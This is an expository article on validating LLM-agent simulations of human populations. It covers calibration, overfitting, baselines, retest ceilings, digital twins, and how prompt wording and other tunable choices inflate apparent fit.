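# Calibration and Overfitting in Validating Simulated Human Populations Built from Language-Model Agents

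## Simulated populations and what it means for one to match history

A simulated population is a set of computer-generated people meant to represent a real group, such as the adults of a city or the voters of a country. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to simulate these people. The model receives a description of a person and generates how such a person might answer or act. Each person simulated this way is called an LLM agent. Social scientists use populations of LLM agents to study how opinions spread and to pilot surveys, and some now use them to predict a policy's effects before anyone adopts it. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study in which simulated adults evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, lists earlier applications, including vaccine hesitancy and a universal basic income in a society of more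 than 10,000 agents.

People usually justify trusting such a simulation by showing that it reproduces recorded data, such as a survey result, an adoption curve, or a year of health statistics. How strongly a match supports the simulation depends on how the builders obtained it.

### Making an LLM agent

The simplest agent is a short text description of a person, called a persona. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) gives the example of a 26-year-old graduate student in a big city, whom the researcher asks what matters most in choosing a job: salary, stability, personal interest or work-life balance. The researcher combines the persona, question and answer options into a prompt, the text that goes into the language model, and records the model's answer. Repeating this with a few thousand different personas produces a tally that looks like the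 results of a survey.

A persona can include far more than age and occupation. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk for about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults and then put the transcripts into the agents' prompts. They tested the agents on questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey, and withheld each person's own answers to those questions. Agents with only a demographic persona gave the real person's answer 60.4% of the time, barely better than the 59.3% achieved by giving everyone the sample's most common answer. Interview transcripts raised the figure to 69.4%, and adding other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so even a very good agent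 could score little higher than that. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that bare demographic labels can also push a model towards a stereotype of the group.

All of this leaves the language model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an openly available model on other participants' self-reports and those participants' answers to the same questions used in the test, and accuracy reached 75.2%.

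The agents in that study answer separately, and the simulated population is the sum of their answers. In the other main design, agents interact over many rounds and read what other agents write. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early example, a game-like town of 25 agents. Each agent started from a one-paragraph persona. The program kept a running record, in ordinary sentences, of what the agent had observed, and at each step it added the recent, important and relevant entries to the prompt. From time to time, the language model condensed the record into broader conclusions, which it used to write plans for the day. For an LLM agent, "memory" means this system of recording, retrieving and condensing observations. In one run, the team gave one agent the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the invitations spread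 through the town, and agents turned up at the right time.

*Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025) is closer to policy work. It presents VacSim, a simulation built to study vaccine hesitancy. VacSim has 100 agents, with personas sampled from the demographics of a large US survey on COVID-19 vaccination. Each round stands for a week. An agent reads news items, a description of the vaccination policy and other agents' posts, writes a post, and then reports on a four-point scale whether it would accept a vaccine. Only the persona and the five most salient "lessons" from earlier weeks go into the next prompt.

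### Hand-written rules

The interacting design revives an older method, the agent-based model, in which group-level results arise from the actions of many individual agents. In the older models, the modeller writes every rule. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives a typical rule, in which an agent buys some amount of a resource if the price is at a certain level and the agent's need has reached a threshold. The most famous model of this kind is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents of two groups sit on a grid, and an agent moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Sharp segregation can follow even when every agent would accept a mixed neighbourhood. Anyone can read the rule, change the threshold and see how the result changes.

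*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) keeps Schelling's model unchanged, except that one agent uses an LLM to judge whether its neighbours are similar to it. In the original model, the agent compares two labels and always gets the same result for the same labels. The LLM instead generates a reply, which the researchers had to test for correctness.

Language models widen the range of behaviour that modellers can simulate. Modellers once had to write down how an agent decides to cooperate, whom it talks to and what it remembers, but a language model can now generate behaviour from a description, as Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. However, nobody can read the rule any more, and wording that looks harmless can act like a rule. In a ten-round game of cooperation and betrayal, Ye and colleagues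 found that changing only the format of a persona, with its meaning held fixed, moved one model's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by one point.

### Calibration, validation and overfitting

The adjustable parts of an LLM-agent simulation include the language model, the prompts, the personas, the memory, the rules of interaction and any numerical parameters. A setting is one complete configuration of all of these. Calibration means changing the setting until the simulation's output agrees with observed data. Validation means testing whether the simulation is accurate enough for a stated use, with evidence that was not used to build or calibrate it.

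*Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016), a review of older models of how new products and practices spread, describes an example that shows how calibration differs from validation. Chica and Rand modeled how people come to buy a mobile app through word of mouth, using three months of records. To calibrate the model, they used a search program to adjust its parameters until the simulated adoption curve was close to the real one over the first 60 days. To validate it, they compared its output with the last 30 days, which were held-out data because the search had not used them. If the model had matched the first 60 days closely but not the last 30, it would have been overfitted, meaning that its agreement with the tuning data did not carry over to new data. The first 60 days alone could not have revealed this, because an overfitted model and a good one can both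 match them closely.

Few modellers tested their models on independent data. The same review describes a model of British home energy use whose builders adjusted its weights to match the installation of loft and cavity-wall insulation from 1996 to 2008 but did not test it on independent data.

Tuning and testing are harder to keep separate with LLM agents. VacSim is a useful example because Hou and colleagues are open about what they did. Each agent reports a probability for each of the four answers about the vaccine. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the answers the agent already favors, and a temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out. If an agent puts 10% on each of the two hesitant answers and 35% and 45% on the two willing ones,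 its chance of giving a hesitant answer is about 6% at T = 0.5 and about 33% at T = 2. The team tried six values of T for each language model and kept the one that brought simulated hesitancy closest to the real starting level of 45%.

Tuning the temperature T to match the starting level of hesitancy is calibration. Hou and colleagues then ran the simulation for 35 weeks under several policies and compared the results with the real hesitancy curve from the same survey. The closest run had an average error of 2.82%. Because the tuning used only the starting level, the later weeks do provide some test of the simulation. But the 2.82% error comes from the best of several runs, and each run assumed a single policy, whereas real governments usually ran a mixture. The team had also adjusted the prompts. Early tests showed that the models were too easily persuaded by pro-vaccine material, so the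 researchers told them to be stubborn where necessary. Hou and colleagues rightly do not treat the match as conclusive.

Authors in this literature use "calibration" to mean several different things. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020), an overview applied to disease models, treats calibration as the way to validate a model, so an epidemic model can count as validated once someone has chosen parameters that give the desired reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) uses "statistical calibration" to mean correcting simulated answers using a human sample. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the term refers to how closely correlations among simulated answers track those in a real panel. For forecasters, it means that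 events they gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The relevant meaning for judging a match with history is adjusting settings to fit data.

### How researchers have validated LLM simulations

The fullest count comes from Larooij and Törnberg's *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), a systematic review published in *Artificial Intelligence Review*. They searched a bibliographic database in March 2025, found 209 papers, followed up reference lists, and kept 35 studies in which several LLM agents influence one another and the stated aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. The review does not cover simulations made of separate survey respondents.

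The 35 studies tested their simulations in five ways. Some asked people, or another language model, to judge whether the behaviour was plausible. Others pointed to a resemblance with well-known social patterns such as echo chambers. Studies also compared their results with earlier models or with data from real people, or ran internal checks such as varying a parameter. Larooij and Törnberg class plausibility judgements and loose resemblances as subjective. Fifteen of the 35 studies relied on subjective assessment alone, and 22 used it as their main method. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider progress over older agent-based models. One person did the coding, so another coder might classify a borderline study or two differently, but this would hardly change the overall results.

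Believability is weak evidence because a typical test asks raters whether a human wrote a conversation, and untrained raters are poor at telling. Researchers who measure the text instead find that the models write at greater length and more politely than people do. Some studies have a language model do the rating, which is close to circular. Even a perfect score for style would not help much in validating a simulation of how a platform's algorithm changes what people share, because the sharing itself needs to be checked.

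Language models make agents much more lifelike, but they may also make validation harder. Larooij and Törnberg first point to opacity. Nobody can trace an LLM agent's choice back to a rule, and the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. The models also misrepresent social groups, often by exaggerating stereotypes. Their training text includes the social-science literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' interaction may only repeat published findings. This leakage most weakens studies that offer a well-known social pattern as their proof. A language model also has no internal check on whether its output is correct, and its behaviour can turn erratic in situations unlike those in its training data, such as a policy that no one has tried.

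The cost of running simulations makes these problems worse. Larooij and Törnberg consider a modest simulation of 100 agents, each with ten interactions per step over 100 steps, which requires 100,000 calls to the language model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a stronger one. Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repetitions of every combination, takes 1,000 runs, or $5,000 and $100,000 respectively. The review gives the stronger model's total as half a million dollars, apparently by mistake. Such costs help explain why most of the 35 studies reported a single run.

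The count is now more than a year and a half old, and the field has grown quickly. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports 4,200 Google Scholar results for "LLM social simulation" from 2026, as of 31 March. There is little sign that testing has kept pace. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a separate review of 21 studies, found that most checked whether simulated averages agree with human ones. Fewer checked the spread around the average, and in those that did, the agents usually varied less than people. Zhao and colleagues found that papers often use evidence about how single agents behave to support claims about the whole group.

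### An invented example: vaccination in a city

In an invented example, a city records the share of its adults vaccinated against a disease at the end of each of twelve months, and the last figure is 62%. A research team creates 10,000 LLM agents to represent the city's adults, each with a persona that includes an age, an occupation and a neighbourhood. The agents receive news, exchange messages with acquaintances and, each month, either get vaccinated or put it off. After the team adjusts the prompts and parameters, the simulated curve passes close to all twelve figures and ends at 62%.

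City officials then bring a question that the records cannot answer. Would publishing vaccination uptake for each neighbourhood raise uptake? The city has never done it. The team can run the simulation with and without publication and report the difference, and the twelve matching figures are its argument for believing that difference. The simulation could match every one of them and still mislead the officials, in four ways:

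- The team may have tuned prompts and parameters until the curve fitted these particular twelve numbers, in which case the fit need not extend even to month thirteen.
- The language model's training data may have contained the city's figures, or news reports about them, so that the agents reproduce a known outcome instead of predicting it.
- The simulation may differ from the city in some lasting way even at its best setting (model discrepancy), with the tuning hiding the gap by pushing some parameter to a false value.
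- The agents may arrive at 62% through the wrong mechanism, for instance by reacting to the news when real residents were copying their neighbours, because different mechanisms can produce the same curve (equifinality) and yet respond quite differently to published neighbourhood figures.

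## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison with human data

The claim that a simulation "reproduces vaccination in the city" is too vague to test, because supporters and critics can each find figures that support their view. A testable claim includes a quantity, a population, a period and the largest error at which the simulation would still be useful. For the invented city, the team might claim that the simulated share of residents aged 18 or over who have had a dose will be within two percentage points of the share in the city's register at the end of months 13, 14 and 15.

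Changing any part of that sentence can change the verdict. For example, doses recorded in a register differ from stated intentions. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, point out that internet text reflects what people say there more than what they do elsewhere, so a language model may predict intentions better than doses.

The tolerated error has to come from the decision. Suppose that publishing neighbourhood figures is worth the trouble only if it raises uptake by three points. A simulation that could be four points out on that difference cannot settle the question, however closely it follows last year's curve. (A simulation can also get the level of uptake right and a policy's effect wrong, so the effect needs tests of its own.)

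Writing the claim down first matters because the same simulation can pass when the claim is worded one way and fail when it is worded another. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) preregistered its predictions and then compared them with residents' answers. Simulated respondents ranked 22 candidate questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but some of the averages were far off. Simulated residents reported walking a few times a week, while real residents reported a few times a month. They also expected more difficulty finding an equivalent home than real residents did. These results give some support for using the simulation to predict which questions will get high or low answers, but not for using it to estimate how much people walk.

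### What to compare

Researchers usually compare averages. In the invented table below, six residents and the six LLM agents built to represent them rate, from 0 to 10, their willingness to have a vaccine and their trust in the health service.

| Resident | Age | Willingness: person | Willingness: agent | Trust: person | Trust: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 40 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| B | under 40 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
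| C | under 40 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 40 or over | 6 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 40 or over | 8 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| F | 40 or over | 10 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| **Average** | | **5** | **5** | **5** | **5** |

The agents' averages match the people's exactly, but every other comparison here shows a difference. The standard deviation of willingness is 3.4 among the people and 0.8 among the agents. Older residents are six points more willing than younger ones, while the agents show no difference between the two age groups. Willingness rises with trust among the people (a correlation of 0.97) but falls with it among the agents (−1). On both questions, every agent gives a different answer from the person it represents.

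Real simulations are less extreme, but they often get the average right and the spread wrong. Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its warmth towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study, but individual ratings varied less than people's, and Bisbee judged the synthetic sample unreliable for statistical inference. Anthis and colleagues describe a starker case, a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20, receives that many points, and gets 20 more for picking exactly one less than the opponent. Language models almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more and had a median of 17.

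For questions with a few fixed answers, the total variation distance is a common way to compare whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares choosing each answer. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% over three answers and the agents split 70%, 20% and 10%, the differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and the distance is 20 points. A fifth of the agents would have to change their answers to match the people's distribution.

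An overall figure can also be right because errors in different groups cancel. If younger agents are ten points too willing and older agents ten points too reluctant, the total for a city with equal numbers of each will be exactly right. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which synthetic samples came within four points of the population figure on frequently asked political questions, while the error within subgroups averaged ten points and could reach thirty in the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in such results, but academic studies find errors of the same kind.

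Correlations between answers matter whenever the claim involves an explanation, such as "distrust keeps people from getting vaccinated". *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) collects the evidence on how well language models reproduce them. The models predict fairly well which pairs of attitudes go together in the general public, but populations of simulated respondents do not reliably reproduce the correlations. In one study, neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced those in the World Values Survey. Several studies found that each agent's answers were too consistent, as if the agent applied one position to every question. In another comparison, a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that generates correlated answers without a language model, did as well as the best LLM respondents.

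Individual accuracy is the most demanding comparison, but a simulation that does well on it can still get the population total wrong. Suppose that 62% of the invented city's adults have had the vaccine. A simulation in which every agent gets vaccinated is right about 62% of individuals but overestimates the city's vaccination rate by 38 points. If each agent instead gets vaccinated at random with a probability of 62%, the total comes out right, but only about 53% of individuals match (0.62² + 0.38²). *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods, cites a similar result with real data from the Eurobarometer survey, where some models reproduced overall and subgroup patterns despite limited agreement with individuals. Poor individual accuracy is therefore acceptable if a team only wants to forecast the city's total, but not if it wants to decide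 which residents should get a reminder.

### Baselines

A score means little until one knows what a method with no insight would have scored. The simplest such method spreads its prediction evenly over the possible answers. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, built this into the score of a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers and choices. If P is the distribution of people's answers, Q the model's prediction, U the even split and TVD the total variation distance, the score is

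S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than the even split scores 0. In the three-answer example above, the even split is only 16.7 points from the human distribution, so the agents' distance of 20 points gives a score of −20, even though they put the three answers in the right order. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average distance across a whole dataset, because the formula is undefined when people split evenly. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. All 45 date from early 2025 or before, and scores rose with model size, so newer models may well do better.

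An even split is an easy baseline to beat, though. Anyone with the survey data can instead predict the overall average for every group, or predict that each person will give the most common answer among people with the same demographics. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four LLMs against a demographic baseline. The baseline correctly predicted 58.9% of responses on the General Social Survey, and no model did better. On the World Values Survey, every model scored between 13.9 and 21.8 points below it. The models still did no better than the baseline when scoring gave partial credit for near misses or used the probabilities they assigned to each answer.

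Such a baseline has an advantage over the language model because it draws on real answers to the same question. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the simulation will be used. A team that already has the survey gains nothing from a simulation that does worse than a lookup table. But if nobody has asked the question yet, no such table exists, and the sensible baselines are last year's figure or the answer to a similar question. The review of statistical methods cites a more encouraging result, in which predictions of overall shares on several Pew surveys beat an even split, a normal curve and the historical average, although errors between the political parties remained.

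*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures simulations and baselines by the number of real respondents who would give an equally accurate estimate. Using the overall result as the estimate for each party group was worth 11 respondents from that group. That is very little, since a poll of 11 people has a standard error of about 15 points. The same baseline was worth 36 respondents across 20 demographic groups in the General Social Survey, where groups differ less. When the researchers added the overall party-survey result to the prompt, the three smallest open models scored between 3 and 9, so their estimates were less accurate than the number in the prompt. Two larger open models reached 14 and 20.

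The paper also tested a more promising method, which uses the simulation only to estimate the gap between the group and the whole population, then adds that gap to the real overall result. For GPT and Claude models, this worked much better when one prompt asked for both the group and population figures, because their errors then tended to cancel.

One more baseline tests whether the agents add anything. A researcher can ask the language model directly what percentage of a group would give each answer, instead of creating thousands of personas. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared the two approaches on political questions from a large US election survey. Asking directly generally gave better averages and distributions, and the advantage was largest for spread. The invented city's team should run this check too. If asking the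 model once for the vaccination curve works as well as simulating 10,000 agents exchanging messages, the match is not evidence in favour of the agents.

### Ceilings

No simulation can be expected to match a survey perfectly, because the survey is itself a sample. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error on a share p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and weighting usually makes it larger. The margin also grows as groups get smaller. In one of its US surveys, Pew Research Center (2026) gives a sampling error of 2.8 points for the 1,967 people aged 65 and over, 5.3 points for the 540 people under 30, 8.0 points for the 229 men under 30, and 7.1 points for the 299 women under 30. The error on the difference between young men and young women is therefore about 10.7 points (the square root of 8.0² + 7.1²). If the survey shows a six-point gap between them, that is too little evidence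 to tell clearly whether a simulation with no gap is wrong or one with a six-point gap is right.

When the score is a correlation, researchers can estimate the limit by splitting the human sample. The pre-testing study randomly divided its respondents into two halves, computed every result in each half, and correlated the two sets of results across questions, repeating this 1,000 times. Because each half has fewer people and so more noise, the raw correlation r between halves slightly underestimates the limit. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts r into the correlation expected between two full-size samples.

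People's own inconsistency limits how accurately an agent can predict their individual answers. Park and colleagues therefore divided the accuracy of their 1,052 interview-based agents by the participants' agreement with themselves on the retest. Anthis and colleagues give the result as 85%. Dividing the averages reported earlier, 69.4% for the agents' accuracy and 79.5% for the participants' self-agreement, gives 87%. The small difference could come from the method of averaging over people or from the version of the study.

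Normalising in this way is fair, since otherwise an agent loses marks for failing to predict a slip or a change of mind. The same review adds that without retests, a comparison of accuracy mixes up the quality of the model with the repeatability of the questions. But the normalised figure sounds better than it is, because it leaves out the baseline. Even the 59.3% from giving everyone the most common answer comes to 75% once divided by 79.5%. A score that uses both reference points is

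(accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

On this scale the interview agents score 50%, because they gained 10.1 of the 20.2 points between the most common answer and the retest. Agents with only a demographic persona score about 5%, and the fine-tuned model scores about 79%.

Retest agreement is not a strict upper limit on accuracy either. Someone who says yes nine times out of ten, at random, gives the same answer twice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecaster who always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. A score slightly above 100% of retest agreement is therefore possible and does not by itself indicate cheating.

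A simulation's own consistency cannot serve as a ceiling. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research group's blog post, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who repeated a survey on plant-based meat with people in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets with three language models. The synthetic samples became quite good at reproducing one another but not equally good at reproducing the people's answers.

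### How close recent simulations come

Some of the most detailed evidence on individuals comes from digital twins, LLM agents each built from one real person's data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their originals in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes. The study later appeared in *Science Advances*, and Gupta's *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026), published in *Science News* that September, probably covers the same work. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompts containing about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including earlier survey answers, cognitive tests and financial decisions. Twins and people then answered new questions about topics such as false news stories and job applications.

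On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins reached an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a prompt with no personal information, and 0.746 for a prompt with 14 demographic facts. The model therefore achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement over random answers without any information about the person. The correlation between twins' and people's answers, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people, averaged about 0.20, against 0.145 with demographics alone. Olivier Toubia, one of the researchers, compared the twins' correlation to the one between people's height and their intelligence.

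This is somewhat at odds with Park and colleagues' result, where rich information about each person raised accuracy by nine points over a demographic persona. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. The General Social Survey asks about long-standing attitudes and circumstances, many of which come up in a two-hour conversation about someone's life, whereas the twins answered questions less closely related to the information in their files. If so, personal data help when they are relevant to the question, and a team cannot assume that accuracy on one subject will hold for another. The twins also erred systematically. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. They behaved more rationally than the people they modeled, trusted others more, and were more comfortable with algorithms that screen job applicants.

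Pew Research Center tested synthetic surveys made with digital twins against its own high-quality polling. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly overall and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

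The finding that agents vary too little is consistent with exaggerated differences between groups. If every simulated Republican gives the typical Republican answer and every simulated Democrat gives the typical Democratic one, each party becomes too uniform and the distance between the parties grows.

The broadest recent test of subgroups is *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026). It gave three leading LLMs personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and compared their answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada covering seven areas, including health, crime and politics. Assigning the survey's overall average to every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for specific groups. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and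 ethnic minorities.

The overall average is a hard baseline to beat, because groups often differ by only a few points and the average already has the right level. A model that got every gap between groups right but misjudged the whole country by eight points would do worse than this baseline. However, Ratto's other results show that the models also got the gaps wrong, compressing them on some topics, exaggerating them on others, and rarely reproducing which groups differed most. The distortions also varied between models, sometimes even for the same group on the same question. This is a serious warning for the invented city, because the officials' policy concerns differences between neighbourhoods, which also differ in income, education and ethnicity.

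Accuracy depends heavily on how familiar the question is. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, another Verasight report, by Morris, Leff and Enns, the agents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. Going from 500 agents to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding respondents to a human survey shrinks the sampling error, but adding agents does not reduce an error that the model makes for all of them. The invented city's 10,000 agents therefore do not make its result more trustworthy than 1,000 would.

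Elections offer a test with a clear outcome and a strong baseline. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 US Senate races in 2026, synthetic surveys missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4 points. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.) The gap is not enormous, and 14 races is a small sample, but a buyer who could read the polling averages for free had no reason to use the simulation.

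### What too little spread rules out

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* argues that LLM agents tend to act as an "average persona", and that this low variance should limit what researchers claim. When GPT-4 played a number-guessing game, it chose the popular numbers 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but it picked less popular numbers much more rarely than people do. Giving agents varied personas does not solve this, since different descriptions can still lead to the same behaviour. Researchers need to measure how much the agents' behaviour varies.

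Variety matters because people react to one another. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, each person joins in once a certain number of others have, and that number is the person's threshold. Suppose 100 residents of the invented city have vaccination thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first gets vaccinated whatever the others do, which sets off the second, then the third, until everyone is vaccinated. Their average threshold is 49.5. If 100 agents who all have that average threshold replace them, nobody gets vaccinated, because nobody goes first.

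The paper therefore recommends that researchers report variance alongside averages, check it more carefully when the research question depends on it, and limit themselves to qualitative group-level patterns when variance is too low. It also notes that when all agents follow much the same rule, mathematicians can often work out the result directly, so it is unclear what the simulation adds.

The advice to report variance is sound, but making only qualitative claims is not always safe. In the threshold example, the lack of spread changes the qualitative pattern from everyone acting to no one acting. Some numerical claims, however, can still be correct when variance is too low, provided that agents answer separately, the claim concerns only the average, as in a poll, and that average is right. The paper acknowledges that questions about central tendencies may need less diversity, and that Schelling's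 segregation appears even when all agents have the same preferences. Low variance matters when the outcome depends on people far from the average. Vaccination spreading by example very likely depends on them, because it needs some people to get vaccinated early and stalls at those who hold out.

### The case that the faults are tractable

Anthis and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but are more hopeful. They name five challenges: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, sycophancy (answers meant to please), alienness (humanlike results from mechanisms that are not humanlike), and poor generalisation to new situations. They consider all five tractable and argue that most studies have tried only a small fraction of the available methods.

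Their remedies address what they think causes the faults. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, which makes them worse at playing people who are neither. A researcher might therefore ask the model to predict a person's answers as an expert would, instead of asking it to play that person. The researcher could also give the model interviews, or the person's own emails and posts, instead of only demographic labels. Developers could fine-tune models on social science data. Anthis and colleagues add that making a chatbot fairer can make a simulation less accurate. For example, a model that portrays half of all chief executives as women is inaccurate, because the great majority are men.

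There is evidence for several of these ideas. Park and colleagues' interviews raised accuracy, and fine-tuning raised it further. Asking a model for a group's distribution works better than role-play. Hu and colleagues confirm that the training that turns a model into an assistant improves predictions where people mostly agree and worsens them where opinion is divided. They also found that simulation ability has a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a demanding test of general knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that better models will help.

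The newer tests make easy progress look less likely. The digital twins had far richer data than most agents but gained almost nothing from it. Morris and colleagues found that newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help, and sometimes made the answers worse. Alienness is the hardest of the five to judge because an agent can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, which comparing answers cannot reveal.

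Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for now only for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility is worse than pursuing a false one. Pre-testing survey questions qualifies, because if the simulation ranks a question wrongly, the researchers find out when people answer it. The invented city's officials would have no such check before publishing the neighbourhood figures.

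## Counting the choices that can be tuned to fit

The invented city's match with its twelve monthly figures is weaker evidence the more versions of the simulation the team ran or could have run. A close fit on the first attempt is much stronger evidence than the same fit on the two-hundredth. Social scientists call the choices that researchers can still make after seeing the data "researcher degrees of freedom", and an LLM simulation has many of them.

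| Choice | Alternatives the city's team might try |
|---|---|
| Language model | Another developer's model, a newer version, a fine-tuned one |
| Persona content | Age and occupation only, or income, politics and past vaccinations too |
| Prompt wording and format | A paragraph, a list or a table; "wary of officials" or "distrusts officials" |
| Temperature | Low, default or high |
| Memory | The last two months or the last six; full messages or a summary |
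| Network | Acquaintances drawn at random, by neighbourhood or by age |
| Rounds | One exchange of messages a month, or four |
| Unreadable replies | Ask again, drop the agent, or count the reply as a refusal |
| Scoring rule | Average error over the year, error in the last month, or correlation with the real curve |
| Reporting | The best run, the average of ten runs, or every run |

Each row has only a few options, but the options multiply across rows. Two language models, five wordings, four temperatures and five networks make 200 settings, not counting the options for the memory or the scoring rule.

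Some of these choices are easy to overlook, such as what the program does when it cannot read an agent's reply. In their cooperation game, Ye and colleagues had it ask once more and, if that failed, count the agent as betraying its partner. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulates laboratory experiments from operations management, allowed up to three attempts. In the city, counting an unreadable reply as "put it off" would lower simulated uptake, while asking again would probably raise it.

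Temperature is the most familiar of these choices, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. *Predicting Effects* found that raising it spread out the simulated answers and brought their distribution closer to people's. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, raising it above each model's default moved the correlations between answers further from the human ones in all three models tested. A team could therefore justify a high or a low temperature by choosing which outcome to score. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tried six temperatures and found no effect distinguishable from ordinary variation between runs. It also notes that several leading models no longer let users set the temperature, though the other choices in the table can still be tuned.

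### Why wording is a tuning parameter

In an older agent-based model, a modeller can shift the curve by changing a number, such as the chance that an agent misses an appointment. With language-model agents, changing "you sometimes put off appointments" to "you usually put off appointments" has the same effect. Adding an instruction to be stubborn also had this effect in Hou and colleagues' vaccine simulation. Wording is harder to keep track of than a number because it has no scale or natural range, and a small edit rarely feels like a new version of the model.

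Manning and Horton (2025) point out in *General Social Agents* that a researcher who tries enough prompts can nearly always find one that fits a given set of human answers. Their example is the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. If people with $20 offer between $6 and $9, a model told to offer a random amount in that range will reproduce their offers, but the same instruction makes no sense when the sum is $5. A model told that it is "self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 offers just as well and still behave sensibly with $5.

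The usual safeguard in machine learning is to split the data at random, tune on one part and test on the other. It fails here because the held-out offers come from the same $20 game. A prompt that merely encodes the answer fits them too, so both prompts pass. Manning and Horton saw this in the 11–20 number game described earlier. Agents based on historical figures or Myers–Briggs personality types, or simply told to pick certain numbers, sometimes matched people in one version but failed in others.

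In the city simulation, the equivalent would be a prompt telling each agent that about three in five similar people get vaccinated within a year. The simulation would end near 62%, but it would be useless for predicting what happens when the city publishes neighbourhood figures.

### 252 ways to simulate the same 85 people

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) measured how much such choices matter for silicon samples, which are survey datasets generated by a language model. Cummins started with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans. He then varied four things, which gave 252 defensible configurations: the language model (nine of them), its temperature or the amount of reasoning it did before answering, how much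 demographic information the prompt contained, and whether the model saw the questions all together, one questionnaire at a time, or one by one.

Two of the three outcomes Cummins checked were the ranking of respondents by score and the distribution of scores. No configuration ranked the simulated respondents in nearly the same order as the real ones. The best rank correlation was 0.40 on one questionnaire and 0.22 on the other, and the worst were negative. The typical configuration's score distribution was further from the human data than two random halves of the human data were from each other.

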